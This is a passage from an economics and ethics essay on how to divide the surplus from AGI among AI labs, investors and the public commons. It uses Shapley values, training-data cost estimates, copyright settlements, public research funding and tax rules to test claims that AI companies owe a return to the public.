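| Lab, capital, commons | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Lab, commons, capital | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Capital, lab, commons | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Capital, commons, lab | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Commons, lab, capital | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Commons, capital, lab | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28.3 | 33.3 | 38.3 |

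The lab gets the least because the other two can do the most without it. For any number of contributors n, the value of contributor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is each group that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of members in it, and v is what a group can produce. For the lab, the formula gives a third of 70, a sixth of 10 and a sixth of 20, which again add up to 28.3.

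Researchers who price training data favor the Shapley value because it is the only division that meets four conditions. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists them: the shares add up to the total, contributors who do the same thing get the same share, anyone who adds nothing gets nothing, and a contributor's share for two tasks combined is the sum of its shares for each.

A Shapley value doesn't measure what people deserve, even though these conditions sound fair. The shares must add up to the total, so the method credits the whole surplus to the contributors, including any part that came from luck. Anyone who thinks nobody deserves a lucky windfall has to subtract it separately. The method also leaves out effort and sacrifice.

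The formula is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing what each group would have produced. For a handful of data sources, a company can find out by training small models with and without each source. But nobody can rerun the last century without public science to see what a lab would have achieved, so the formula's inputs for AGI as a whole will always be estimates.

### Orders of joining that could never happen

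The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which people could join the economy, including absurd ones. Behrle asks how much an investment bank analyst would contribute as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. The question has no sensible answer, because an economy that small would have no such job. It would have no job for an engineer who trains AI models either.

The problem also comes up in practice. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, note that large language models need a lot of data to produce meaningful results, while the Shapley value puts weight on what very small groups can do. *AME* (2026) proposes a way to divide credit for AI-generated images among the training images, the base model and the fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task). It finds that weak contributors get undeserved credit in small groups,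 and adds a penalty to remove that credit. If we go further in our example and ignore everything that pairs can produce, the lab, its capital and the commons get 33.3 each, which is 5 points more for the lab and 5 fewer for the commons.

Another approach is to count only the orders that the production process allows. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) develops a version of this for AI models, using records of which contributions depended on which earlier ones. Data and published research existed before any AGI lab, so it might seem natural to put the commons first every time. Only the last two orders in the table would then count, giving the lab 45, capital 55 and the commons nothing.

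The order in which inputs arrived helps trace who relied on whom, but it's a poor guide to how much each contributed. Developers sometimes argue that the data and research papers were there for years and nobody built AGI until they did. By the same reasoning, flour contributes nothing to bread, because the miller finished before the baker started. An input that comes first produces nothing until the others arrive, so counting only the order gives the later arrivals all the credit for the combination.

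### A second lab

Suppose the example has two equally good labs instead of one, and that having both produces no more than having one. Whichever lab arrives second adds nothing. Averaged over all 24 orders of arrival, each lab gets 8.3, capital gets 38.3 and the commons gets 45. The two labs together get 16.7, compared with 28.3 for the single lab, even though the first lab is as skilled as before. With five equal labs, each would get about 1.4.

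Marginal product gives the labs even less credit. If either of the two labs disappeared, the other would do the job, so each has a marginal product of zero. This seems too severe. If two lifeguards pull a drowning child out of the water together, and either could have done it alone, it would be odd to say that neither deserves any thanks. The Shapley value avoids that result by splitting the credit between them.

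The AI industry resembles the example with several labs more than the one with a single lab. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone could download, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind. In science and technology, people who start from the same published knowledge often reach the same result at about the same time, which suggests that the result owes much to that shared knowledge. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace developed the theory of natural selection independently, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

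When a rival is slightly behind, it makes more sense to measure the first lab's contribution in time. In the hypothetical year described earlier, AI produced a surplus of $740 billion. If a rival would have built the same AGI three months later, the first lab added about three months of surplus, or $185 billion, and capital and the commons would have a claim to part of that. The contribution is very large but happens once, whereas the company's shares keep paying in later years, when the rival's system would have been just as good.

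The size of a contribution also depends on what we imagine removing. Economists define a worker's marginal product as the output that would be lost if nobody replaced the worker and the employer made the best use of everyone who remained. If a lab had never existed, many of its researchers would have worked for a competitor, so the loss might be small. If those researchers had never learned machine learning, the loss could be much larger. The company's claim is therefore weaker than the combined claim of the people who worked there.

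### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably reply that their rivals may exist only because of them. Suppose ten companies have the same research papers and can afford the same chips. Most experts doubt that a much larger model will be much better, so nine of the companies decide not to spend the money on one. The tenth builds it, and it is much better. Within two years the other nine have built similar models.

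A fair test of whether the pioneer was replaceable has to look at the date of its decision to try, not at the state of the industry years later. Counting ten equal labs now wrongly gives the pioneer almost nothing, because it persuaded the others to try. If the followers could have produced nothing without the pioneer's example, they add nothing whether they are counted before or after it, so their Shapley value is zero and the pioneer's goes back to 28.3. If the other nine would instead have taken two more years to try, the pioneer brought AGI forward by two years. In the hypothetical economy, that is worth about $1.5 trillion, eight times as much as a three-month lead.

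The nine companies that declined can't claim a share by arguing that their caution left the field open to others. Behrle, who doesn't favor large rewards for contribution, makes a related point about scarce labor. Other people make a worker's skill scarce by not doing the same work, but it isn't obvious that they deserve any credit for an omission.

Developers also contribute skill. GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a published conversation, includes a forecast that AGI will need new ideas, research at a larger scale and "complex systems integration engineering", along with societal inputs and infrastructure. In our example, capital and the commons could produce only 30 without the lab. The people at the lab raise that to 100 by knowing how to design a training run, find the fault when it fails and turn the result into something people can use. Anyone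 who says that the public made AGI because it supplied the data leaves out this contribution.

These arguments support some developers' claims much more than others'. The pioneer's claim belongs to the people who made the early decision and did the early work. An engineer who joined in 2026, however talented, did so after the bet had succeeded, when several companies were competing to hire people with the same skills. The early investors also took part in the bet, but what they deserve depends partly on the price of the risk they took, which has to be calculated separately.

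### Who counts as one contributor

All the figures so far treat the commons as a single contributor. To see how much this choice matters, take a simpler case in which the lab, its capital and the commons are all essential, so that any two of them produce nothing without the third. Whichever is added last gets credit for the whole 100. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

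Splitting the commons into data, research and infrastructure, all of them essential, brings the number of essential inputs to five. Each arrives last in a fifth of the orders, so the public's share rises from 33% to 60%, although nothing about the world has changed. The lab can raise its own share in the same way by listing research, engineering and management separately.

| How we list the essential inputs | Lab | Capital | Public |
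|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, capital, commons | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Commons split into three | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Lab split into three | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Lab and commons both split into three | 43% | 14% | 43% |

People who write about AI list its inputs differently. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) names three: data, computing power and algorithms. A speech published by Library Learning Space (2026) names four: talent, computing power, energy and data. If every input is essential and therefore gets an equal share, data gets a third under the first list and a quarter under the second. Both lists are reasonable for their own purposes, but neither was written to divide wealth.

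Splitting a group can also reduce its total share if its members can replace one another. Suppose an AI model needs the lab and the work of any tenth of all writers. If the writers count as one group, both the lab and the writers are essential, so each side gets half. If every writer counts separately, the lab joins after a tenth of the writers in about 90% of the possible orders, so it gets about 90% and the writers together get about 10%.

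The Authors Guild reports that the court in a case over Meta's use of pirated books described books as "especially valuable training data". Removing one novel from the training set would hardly change the model, but removing every book might change it a good deal. A company that wants to pay writers little can cite the effect of removing one novel, and a writers' union can cite the effect of removing all the books. Both may be right about the facts, because they are measuring different contributions.

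Lee and colleagues show that when each data supplier counts as one contributor, a supplier can often raise its total payment by splitting its data among several shell companies, while a rival whose data hasn't changed gets less. Their proof assumes that the suppliers' data come from the same source and that extra data bring diminishing gains of a particular form. They propose calculating a Shapley value for each piece of data and adding up the values for each owner. Splitting a company then doesn't change anyone's total payment, and they prove that no other method meets all their conditions.

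This works for training data because the data has an obvious smallest unit, such as one image, but AGI as a whole has no such unit. The solution gives the writers 10% only because we counted them one by one and the lab as a single block. We could also count the lab's employees one by one, but then we would have to decide whether to count everyone who worked on the power grid.

It makes sense to treat people as one contributor if they decide together whether to take part, as the staff of a company roughly do. Writers mostly don't, though they might if they had a union. But that standard favors people who are already organized, and being unorganized is a strange reason to deserve less. Anyone who presents a Shapley value for AGI should therefore try several reasonable groupings and report the range of results. If the results vary widely, the calculation hasn't settled who deserves what.

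### Mulligan's case that AI companies deserve little

Mulligan applies the Shapley value to AI companies in "What Do AI Companies Deserve?", a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Ethics*. He separates what developers add to their models, such as fine-tuning, from what other people or the public add, such as algorithms and training data. He counts the algorithms as only partly someone else's work. He argues that the companies don't deserve all of their income because they didn't contribute these important elements. He concludes that this general point is robust and that the income they deserve is plausibly small. He proposes a tax that depends on how capable each AI system is.

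As long as at least one essential input comes from outside the company, the company's Shapley value is less than the total, however we list the contributors. A developer who claims to deserve all the income has to claim that the company made or paid for everything important it used, and no developer can plausibly do that.

The claim that the deserved income is small is more fragile, because it depends on how we count the inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three essential inputs, fine-tuning, algorithms and data, and that each gets equal credit. If the company gets all the credit for fine-tuning and half the credit for algorithms, its share is 50%. If we add computing power as a fourth input and credit it to the company, the share rises to 62.5%. If we instead leave out computing power and split the data into five essential kinds, the share falls to about 21%. Whether any of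 these shares counts as small is debatable, and even 21% of the income of a company that built AGI would be a vast sum.

Behrle recounts an example from Mulligan's earlier work that owners of computing power might like. A capitalist supplies tools to two identical workers, and nobody can produce anything without the tools. With them, one worker can produce $10 and two can produce $17. The Shapley value gives the capitalist $9 and each worker $4. If each worker instead received the $7 that would be lost by their leaving, the capitalist would keep only $3. A method that treats the tools as one indispensable block can therefore give their owner a very large share.

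Competition gives Mulligan's conclusion firmer support. When several labs can do the same job, each lab's share falls, whether we count the commons as one contributor or as three. If the labs were close to interchangeable, each would deserve a small income, though a lab that was years ahead of the others might deserve more.

Another way to handle the uncertainty is to put the burden of proof on the companies. Vincent, who has written about paying people for their data, proposes a tax based on the presumption that AI companies rely on the commons unless they can trace their models' capabilities to particular data. Companies know far more than the public does about how they trained their models, so it's reasonable to ask them for the evidence. The presumption would stop companies from gaining by keeping their records secret, though it wouldn't reveal what anyone contributed.

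### People who are productive only together

Behrle objects that even if we can find out exactly how much difference each worker makes, the worker cannot take full credit for it.

The argument starts with a story about a magical house. One hundred people build it out of mud and thatch, and each contributes so little that the house would have been built without that person. The house multiplies whatever they put inside it by a hundred. Ninety-nine of the builders can grow one bushel of wheat each, and the last can grow ten. They put in 109 bushels and take out 10,900.

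The last builder's marginal product is 1,000 bushels, and everyone else's is 100. If people deserve their marginal products, she deserves ten times as much as each of the others. But most of her 1,000 bushels came from the house, and all the builders contributed equally to building it. That work doesn't show up in anyone's marginal product, because no single builder made any difference to whether the house went up.

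Behrle suggests that roughly half the credit for each person's marginal product should go to the group that built the house. The best farmer would then get about 555 bushels and the others about 105 each. This reduces her advantage, but she would still get more than five times as much as each of them.

Behrle argues that real economies are full of cases like the house. A television is worth nothing as a television without shops, shipping, electricity and people who make programs. Behrle conjectures that for any worker, many separate groups could each reduce the worker's marginal product to zero by stopping work. If ten groups could each do that, each makes as much difference to the worker's contribution as the worker does. So the size of the contribution is mostly a fact about other people, and the aboutness principle, which Mulligan himself defends, implies that the worker can't deserve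 much on the basis of it.

Electricity workers may also depend on the engineer, but Behrle argues that this doesn't earn her as much credit as she loses by depending on them, because one person usually makes very little difference to how productive others are. One more worker using the same machines often makes the others slightly less productive on average. Road workers together make an enormous difference to everyone, but the roads are fine if one of them stays home.

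This answer is weakest for the people who build AGI. The example of workers sharing machines depends on two people being unable to fully use the same machine at once, but everyone can use an idea at the same time. If one researcher discovers a better way to train AI, the discovery might make millions of people more productive. So the best reply to Behrle is that a few inventors do make a large individual difference to what everyone else can do.

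Behrle considers a reply like this, in which an entrepreneur makes everyone more productive, and argues that the entrepreneur's contribution also depends on what others do together. If the electricity workers stopped, the discovery would be useless too. That shows that the inventor shares the credit, but not that the inventor's part is worth little money. The argument also runs into the grouping problem, because the number of groups an inventor depends on is a matter of how we count them, and the people who supply electricity could be counted as one group or five.

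Suppose we accept Behrle's picture anyway and divide the credit equally among a lab and ten groups it couldn't do without. Behrle doesn't offer this formula, and the number ten is arbitrary, but it gives a sense of scale. If the lab brought AGI forward by two years, its eleventh of the resulting surplus is about $135 billion. If it was three months ahead of a rival, its eleventh is about $17 billion. Everyone at the lab would have to share that amount, which is less than the hypothetical founder's shares alone are worth.

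## Counting the data, research and infrastructure the public supplied

Splitting credit between a lab and the groups it couldn't do without requires knowing what those groups supplied. Some sold their input at a market price, while others never knew that anyone had taken theirs. How an input was obtained matters as much as how important it was, and so does what the lab would have done without it.

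### What the labs paid for

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13 billion. Zitron, who saw the audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development, up from $7.81 billion the year before. Of the $19.18 billion, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, most likely for the computing power to train models. The remaining $8.6 billion covered researchers' pay and all other research expenses, so the research staff cost less than the computing power.

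Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and had revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. Revenue over those months was $33.2 billion, so customers were by then paying enough to cover the computing bill.

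Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth a much larger sum, about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic has only promised this money, though, and about half of it is due after 2030. A lab's computing bill also covers running existing models for customers, which helps build AGI only by bringing in money.

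### The price of rewriting the internet

Nobody keeps similar accounts of what the public contributed. The largest contribution is probably training data, which includes the books, academic papers, computer code and forum posts that a language model learns from. Most of it comes from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. Developers usually disclose how much text they used but not which text.

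Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write a language model's training data again. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a novel. A training set of 10 trillion words, roughly the size of a large recent set, would cost about $21 billion.

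They applied this method to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and found that the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

The ratio is a poor guide to contribution because it rises whenever a lab trains more cheaply. DeepSeek's ratio is high largely because the company spent little on training. The public's data doesn't become twice as important when clever engineering halves a lab's computing bill.

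The amount is also very uncertain. The fifteenth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $32 million for about 40 million words, or 80 cents a word. At that rate, 10 trillion words would cost $8 trillion. The lower estimate of $21 billion is close to OpenAI's research budget for 2025, while $8 trillion exceeds anything the labs have spent or promised. If the web vanished, a lab would commission far less text and choose it more carefully, so neither figure is what it would pay.

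The cost of producing training data doesn't show how much the data contributes to a model's value. Retyping every phone book ever printed would cost a fortune, but nobody would pay a fortune for the result. Kandpal and Raffel's cost estimates therefore don't support the conclusion Williams (2026) draws from them in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, that training material accounts for most of a model's value and the work done inside AI companies is incidental by comparison. Williams's better argument is that rival companies reuse the same public collections. This shared data may explain much of what all their models can do, though not why one outperforms another.

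### Why one person's data is worth so little

A writer who threatens to withhold her work from an AI company has almost no bargaining power. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) attribute this to the small effect that a few pieces of data have on a model. But they think losing the whole digital commons would severely hinder the most capable models.

A model learns mostly from patterns that many texts share. If one baker deletes her blog about sourdough, the model can learn the same things from thousands of other pages, but it could learn very little about bread if everyone who ever wrote about baking deleted their work. Some texts have no substitute, such as the only published grammar of an endangered language.

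Paying by the word wouldn't make individual writers rich either. Suppose AI companies put $10 billion a year into a fund and divided it equally among 10 trillion words. The author of a 70,000-word novel would get $70 a year, and someone who wrote a 500-word forum post would get 50 cents. Most of these writers couldn't get even that much by bargaining alone.

The kinds of text in a model's training data matter more than any single text. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 small language models on different selections of data and found that including books and varied web pages helped across a broad range of tasks. But a lab can do without much copyrighted text. In 2025, Kandpal, Raffel and others trained small models only on public-domain or openly licensed text. These models performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of similar size, which were trained with similar amounts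 of computing.

This result weakens copyright holders' claims more than the public's, because the replacement text included old books, government documents, Wikipedia and free software, which are also part of the commons. The experiment used small models, so we can't tell from it how far behind a leading lab would fall under the same restriction.

Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* notes that the public's data is also hard to count in practice because companies don't value all data equally and don't have to disclose how they value it. An outsider who counted the words in a dataset still wouldn't know which ones a lab thought worth training on ten times.

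### Data that AI companies make or buy

Labs increasingly use synthetic data, which is text that AI models write. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that synthetic text could provide a significant part of the benefit of human text. In late 2024, Microsoft released Phi-4, a small model whose training mix was about 40% synthetic data. Labs can also have a model attempt mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, then train it on the successful attempts.

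A model that writes synthetic training text usually learned to write from human text, so a company that trains a new model on that output still depends indirectly on what the public wrote. A developer could argue that synthetic data is nonetheless shrinking the public's contribution. That is plausible for some skills, such as programming, where a model can try thousands of solutions that no person ever wrote.

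Commissioned data is different because the people who make it get paid. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for data work of all kinds. A doctor who agrees to write model answers for $50 an hour has sold her contribution, so she can claim more only by arguing that the price was unfair. A worker who gets $1 an hour can make that argument more easily.

Companies also buy licenses to existing material. The Atlantic, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley and the social media site Reddit have sold them. Reddit disclosed in 2024 that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. The people who wrote the posts weren't parties to those contracts. So even when a company can show that it paid for its data, the money may have gone to the website's owner.

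### The Bartz settlement

The largest known payment to authors is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit. In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company for using their books without permission. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training AI on copyrighted books is fair use, which needs no permission. He left the claims over Anthropic's downloading of over 7 million copies from two pirate libraries to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Anthropic settled before that trial.

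A second judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Authors and publishers had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). After lawyers' fees of about $102 million, nearly $3,200 remains per claimed book before other expenses, and authors often have to share this money with their publishers.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement compensates authors for piracy, so it is not a market price for a book's contribution to AI. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the books. They can still sue over its models' outputs and its future conduct. Anthropic also stated that it used neither pirate library to train any model it has released commercially.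 If so, authors received $1.5 billion for books that contributed nothing to those models. But an author whose book Anthropic bought secondhand and scanned received nothing, even if the book helped train a commercial model.

The settlement equals about 8% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Williams estimates that total payments to the people who built the commons are in the low billions of dollars, most of it from this case. Most people who have written something on the web have been paid nothing.

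### Research that came before the labs

Governments paid for much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. The US Navy funded the perceptron, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958. In 1986, researchers at two American universities popularized backpropagation, the method that lets a network learn from its errors. In 2004, when most companies had little interest in the field, a Canadian institute with government support began funding a small group of neural network researchers. Three people at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest in 2012 with a network they trained on two gaming chips.

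Governments also paid for much of the early internet. The US Defense Department started its forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969. The National Science Foundation spent about $200 million between 1986 and 1995 on the network that connected American universities. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gave the software for the World Wide Web to the public in 1993. Without this work, AI developers might not have had a huge stock of digital text to train their models on. But the foundation's $200 million is about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, which is another reason not to measure a contribution by its cost.

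Private money played a larger part in developing chips, though governments helped at certain points. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and Nvidia funded the development of its graphics chips mainly by selling them to video game players. The American military and the Apollo program bought many of the first integrated circuits, when they were too expensive for most other customers. In 1987, Taiwan's government supplied about 48% of the starting capital of TSMC, the company that now makes most advanced AI chips. It received shares in return, so the Taiwanese public was paid for its contribution.

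Companies can also point to the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017. They built on attention, a technique that academics in Montreal and Bremen had introduced in 2014, and tested their design on translations that included European Parliament proceedings. Still, Google paid for the decisive step. OpenAI and Anthropic then used the transformer for free, so if they owe anyone for it, they owe Google at least as much as the public.

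It is hard to say how much would have been lost without public money. Several people discovered versions of backpropagation independently, so no single grant was essential to it. The public has a stronger claim for funding neural network research when companies had lost interest, for the same reason that a pioneering lab does.

Williams draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler to explain why science works this way. Benkler argued that loosely organized groups can produce some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than companies, because the work requires many small contributions from people with different expertise. His main examples are projects like Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's AI servers. Many Linux contributors were volunteers, though companies have long paid programmers to work on it too.

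### Electricity, schools and tax breaks

A data center that pays the full price of its electricity, including any new power lines, owes nothing more for its use of the grid. But utilities often spread the cost of new lines across all their customers. If a utility builds $600 million of lines for a data center and recovers a third of the cost from households, those households have contributed $200 million.

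American public schools spend around $16,000 per pupil each year, or about $208,000 over thirteen years. If all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had gone through such schools, their schooling would have cost about $1.1 billion. Many of them grew up abroad, so taxpayers in other countries paid part of the cost. It is harder to decide how much credit the public deserves for this spending, because educated workers repay some of it through income tax and the same schools also trained the staff of companies that didn't build AGI.

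Direct subsidies are the easiest public inputs to identify. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, opposes special taxes on AI but would also end the subsidies. He lists energy credits for plants that power data centers, federal money for chip factories under the Chips Act, and the cash grants and property tax cuts that some states offer. The 2022 act set aside $39 billion for factory grants. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, a sales tax exemption for the industry cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Without the exemption, companies might have built in another state, so it may have affected where data centers were built more than how many were built. Data centers also host much besides AI.

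The dispute is over a much bigger tax rule, a 2025 law that permanently lets American businesses deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it, rather than over several years as under the older method. Michel calls this "equal treatment, not a handout."

Suppose a profitable company buys $100 million of chips and pays 21% tax on its profits. Deducting the full cost now saves it $21 million in tax right away. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves the same total, but in yearly amounts of $4.2 million, starting now. At 8% interest, those savings are worth about $18.1 million today, so the immediate deduction is worth about $2.9 million more.

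Supporters reply that companies already deduct wages immediately, and that the rule stops the tax from discouraging investment. After the deduction, the chips cost the company $79 million. If they bring in $108 million a year later, the company keeps 79% of that, or $85.3 million, and earns the same 8% it would have earned without the tax. The state has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds, and it still collects tax on excess profit.

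Critics compare the rule with an ordinary income tax, under which a company deducts the cost of equipment as it wears out. The $2.9 million is a subsidy by that standard, and the US Treasury's list of tax breaks includes rapid deductions for equipment. The normal return on the chips is untaxed, while a saver pays tax on her bank interest. If the company borrows to buy the chips and also deducts the interest, it may receive a net subsidy for investing.

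Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about what a normal tax looks like. An inventory of public support should list the $2.9 million separately and leave out the other $18.1 million, which the company would have saved anyway. The rule also covers every kind of business, and a company with no taxable profits gets no immediate benefit from it. Within AI, the profitable cloud companies that own the data centers have probably benefited most so far.

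| Input | Who supplied it | Payment | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Hundreds of millions of writers | Almost none | Much weaker models, unless labs paid for replacements |
| Licensed and commissioned data | Publishers, platforms, hired workers | Agreed fees, though platforms seldom share them | Weaker models in some fields |
| Early neural network research and the internet | Taxpayers, universities, volunteers | Salaries and grants, but no share of AI profits | Probably a delay of many years |
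| The transformer | Google | None from rival labs | A delay of unknown length |
| Electricity | Utilities and their customers | Mostly full price | No large models |
| Schooling | Taxpayers in many countries | Partly repaid through income tax | Too few skilled staff |
| Data center tax breaks | State and local taxpayers | Some jobs and local tax | Often the same buildings elsewhere |

Web text and published research are the largest inputs apart from those that labs or their staff largely paid for, and they are also the two for which there are no invoices.

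### Making companies trace their data

There are no invoices for the data the public supplied, so Vincent's 2026 proposal would estimate the public's contribution from what an AI system can do. The more capable a profitable system is, the larger the share of its excess profit the state would presume came from the commons. In 2021, he and his colleagues had suggested taxing companies according to how much they depend on public data, using the number of users as a rough measure.

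A company could lower that share with evidence. It would list its data sources, show how it acquired each one, and record how much it used each in training. It would also train versions of the model without particular sources, to show which ones produced the abilities in question. Independent auditors would check the results, and the tax authority would set the rules. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the data used to generate it, so a company couldn't avoid them by having an old model rewrite text from the web.

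In Vincent's example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year in excess profit and the presumed share is 50%, so the company would owe tax on $5 billion. If it could show that half the data that mattered came from licensed or similarly fair sources, it would owe tax on $2.5 billion. Vincent offers the 50% only as a placeholder.

The same redundancy that makes one writer's data nearly worthless would also complicate the tests. Suppose a company licenses a newspaper archive and also scrapes thousands of web pages that report the same events. Removing either source barely changes the model, but removing both leaves it without information about the events. The auditors would need a rule for dividing credit between overlapping sources, and that rule could determine much of the tax bill.

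Using capability as the starting point also penalizes skilled developers. If two labs train on the same public text and one builds a much better model through superior engineering, that lab is presumed to owe the commons more, although it took nothing more. Vincent acknowledges that capability has many sources and that its link to data may eventually break. A fixed presumed share for all profitable systems would avoid this penalty, but it would treat a company that depends heavily on the commons the same as one that hardly does, at least until each produces its evidence.

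## Judging whether using shared knowledge creates a debt

Vincent's tax assumes that a company owes something for using the commons. Yet people use shared knowledge all the time without owing anyone for it. An engineer who designs a bridge with calculus doesn't pay the heirs of Newton and Leibniz. Someone who thinks AI companies do owe a debt needs an argument like this one:

1. AI companies made their systems from a common stock of writing, data and research.
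2. The companies themselves produced only a small part of that stock.
3. They used it deliberately, and they profit from what they made with it.
4. People who profit by deliberately using what others made together owe those others a return.
5. Everyone alive either helped to make the stock or inherited it.
6. So the companies owe a return to everyone.

The moral case for a debt depends on step 4. The first three steps are factual claims and largely true, and step 5 identifies who should be paid. A company could accept those four steps and still reply that it owes the public thanks but no money, because it took nothing away from anyone.

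The companies don't deserve the whole surplus, but we still need step 4 to explain why the part they don't deserve should go to the public. If the wind blows a $100 bill into your garden, you don't deserve it, but your neighbors don't deserve it either.

### Knowledge as an inheritance

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, made a version of this argument in 2000 when commenting on a proposal for a universal basic income. He noted that people in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones, and that laziness doesn't explain the gap. He thought most of the gap came from social capital, mainly stored knowledge, including the skills to run organizations and governments. He guessed that social capital produces at least about 90% of income in countries like the United States, and he held that all members of a society own this capital jointly.

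On that basis, a flat income tax of 90% would return the money to its owners. Simon thought even a 70% tax would pay for all existing government programs and still give every American about $8,000 a year. Someone who made $100,000 would keep $30,000, three times what Simon thought the person had really earned.

The 90% is a marginal product, so it overstates how much of the income we can credit to social capital. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in a rich country and would earn $5,000 in a poor one. Removing the rich country's social capital would eliminate 90% of the income, but removing the worker would eliminate all of it. If we count the worker and the social capital as one contributor each, the Shapley value gives the social capital 45%. Even if the worker could produce nothing without the social capital, its share would rise only to 50%.

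*Unjust Deserts* (Alperovitz and Daly, 2008) uses the history of economic growth to reach a figure close to Simon's. Daly's excerpt from the book, *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, cites Robert Solow's finding that nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 came from technical change, broadly defined. It also cites the economist William Baumol's estimate that innovation since 1870 accounts for nearly 90% of today's output. These figures are good evidence that knowledge matters more than extra machines or longer hours, but they include inventions that private companies paid for. If a carmaker develops a faster assembly line, the extra cars count as growth from technical change, even though the public didn't supply the idea.

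In *Unjust Deserts*, Lardner's interview with both writers, Daly argues that if Bill Gates had never been born, his competitors would have supplied similar software, but without the knowledge he built on, we would still be counting on our fingers. Daly concludes that Gates deserves only what he could have achieved without that knowledge, which is next to nothing. The comparison is unfair because Daly removes one programmer but all of human knowledge. If we removed every programmer, we would have no software either, and if we removed one old idea, somebody else would probably have had it.

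Daly's moral argument is better than his arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on anyone owing a debt. He compares all of us to rich heirs because nobody alive created the knowledge we inherited. He concludes that nobody deserves more from it than anyone else, so we should share its benefits more equally.

Watson (2009), in a review of *Unjust Deserts*, objects that if past society produced today's wealth, the claim to it belongs to past society rather than to its present members. He argues that each generation settles its debt to the last by passing knowledge on to the next. He is right that we can't collect debts on behalf of the dead, but people can inherit something without being owed a debt. If a woman dies without a will, her three children have equal claims to her house, and the one who moved in first can't justify keeping it by saying that the others didn't build it.

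Knowledge is unlike a house, though, because all three children can use their mother's recipes at once. An equal claim to the recipes might mean only that each child may cook from them. By that reasoning, everyone already has an equal share of the published research behind AI, since anyone may read it. But the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whose proposal Simon was discussing, regards taxes on high incomes as a fee for using lucky opportunities, which people don't have equally. Very few people who read a paper on neural networks, for example, can spend $100 million testing its ideas. Van Parijs thinks people have a claim to part of the proceeds as members of a community, whatever they contributed or need.

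### The tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that using shared knowledge does create a debt. They call humanity's accumulated ideas, data and methods the global tree of knowledge, and they make one argument from what we inherited and another from what people contribute now. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so his own employer would be among those that owe the debt.

In the argument from inherited knowledge, science is a practice that people have kept up for centuries for everyone's benefit, with a norm that whoever uses the shared knowledge should add to it. Researchers usually do that by publishing. Publishing everything about advanced AI could be dangerous, and it might not give enough back. A company could instead provide useful services, or fund the education and health of the people who will continue the work.

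This partly answers Watson, because the practice still exists and its members repay it by passing benefits on to others. It also suggests that a company that publishes important discoveries owes less than one that keeps them secret. Google gave back a good deal when it published the transformer. But a debt to science seems to call for payments to schools and laboratories, and justifying a payment to everyone requires a further argument.

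The argument from present contributions is meant to supply that step. AI depends on teachers, miners who dig up the metals in chips, transport and power workers, and taxpayers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that wages and prices give all these people a fair return, and they think everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, however small their part. But the miner's complaint is mainly that the wage was too low, and it would be just as strong if the metal had gone into washing machines.

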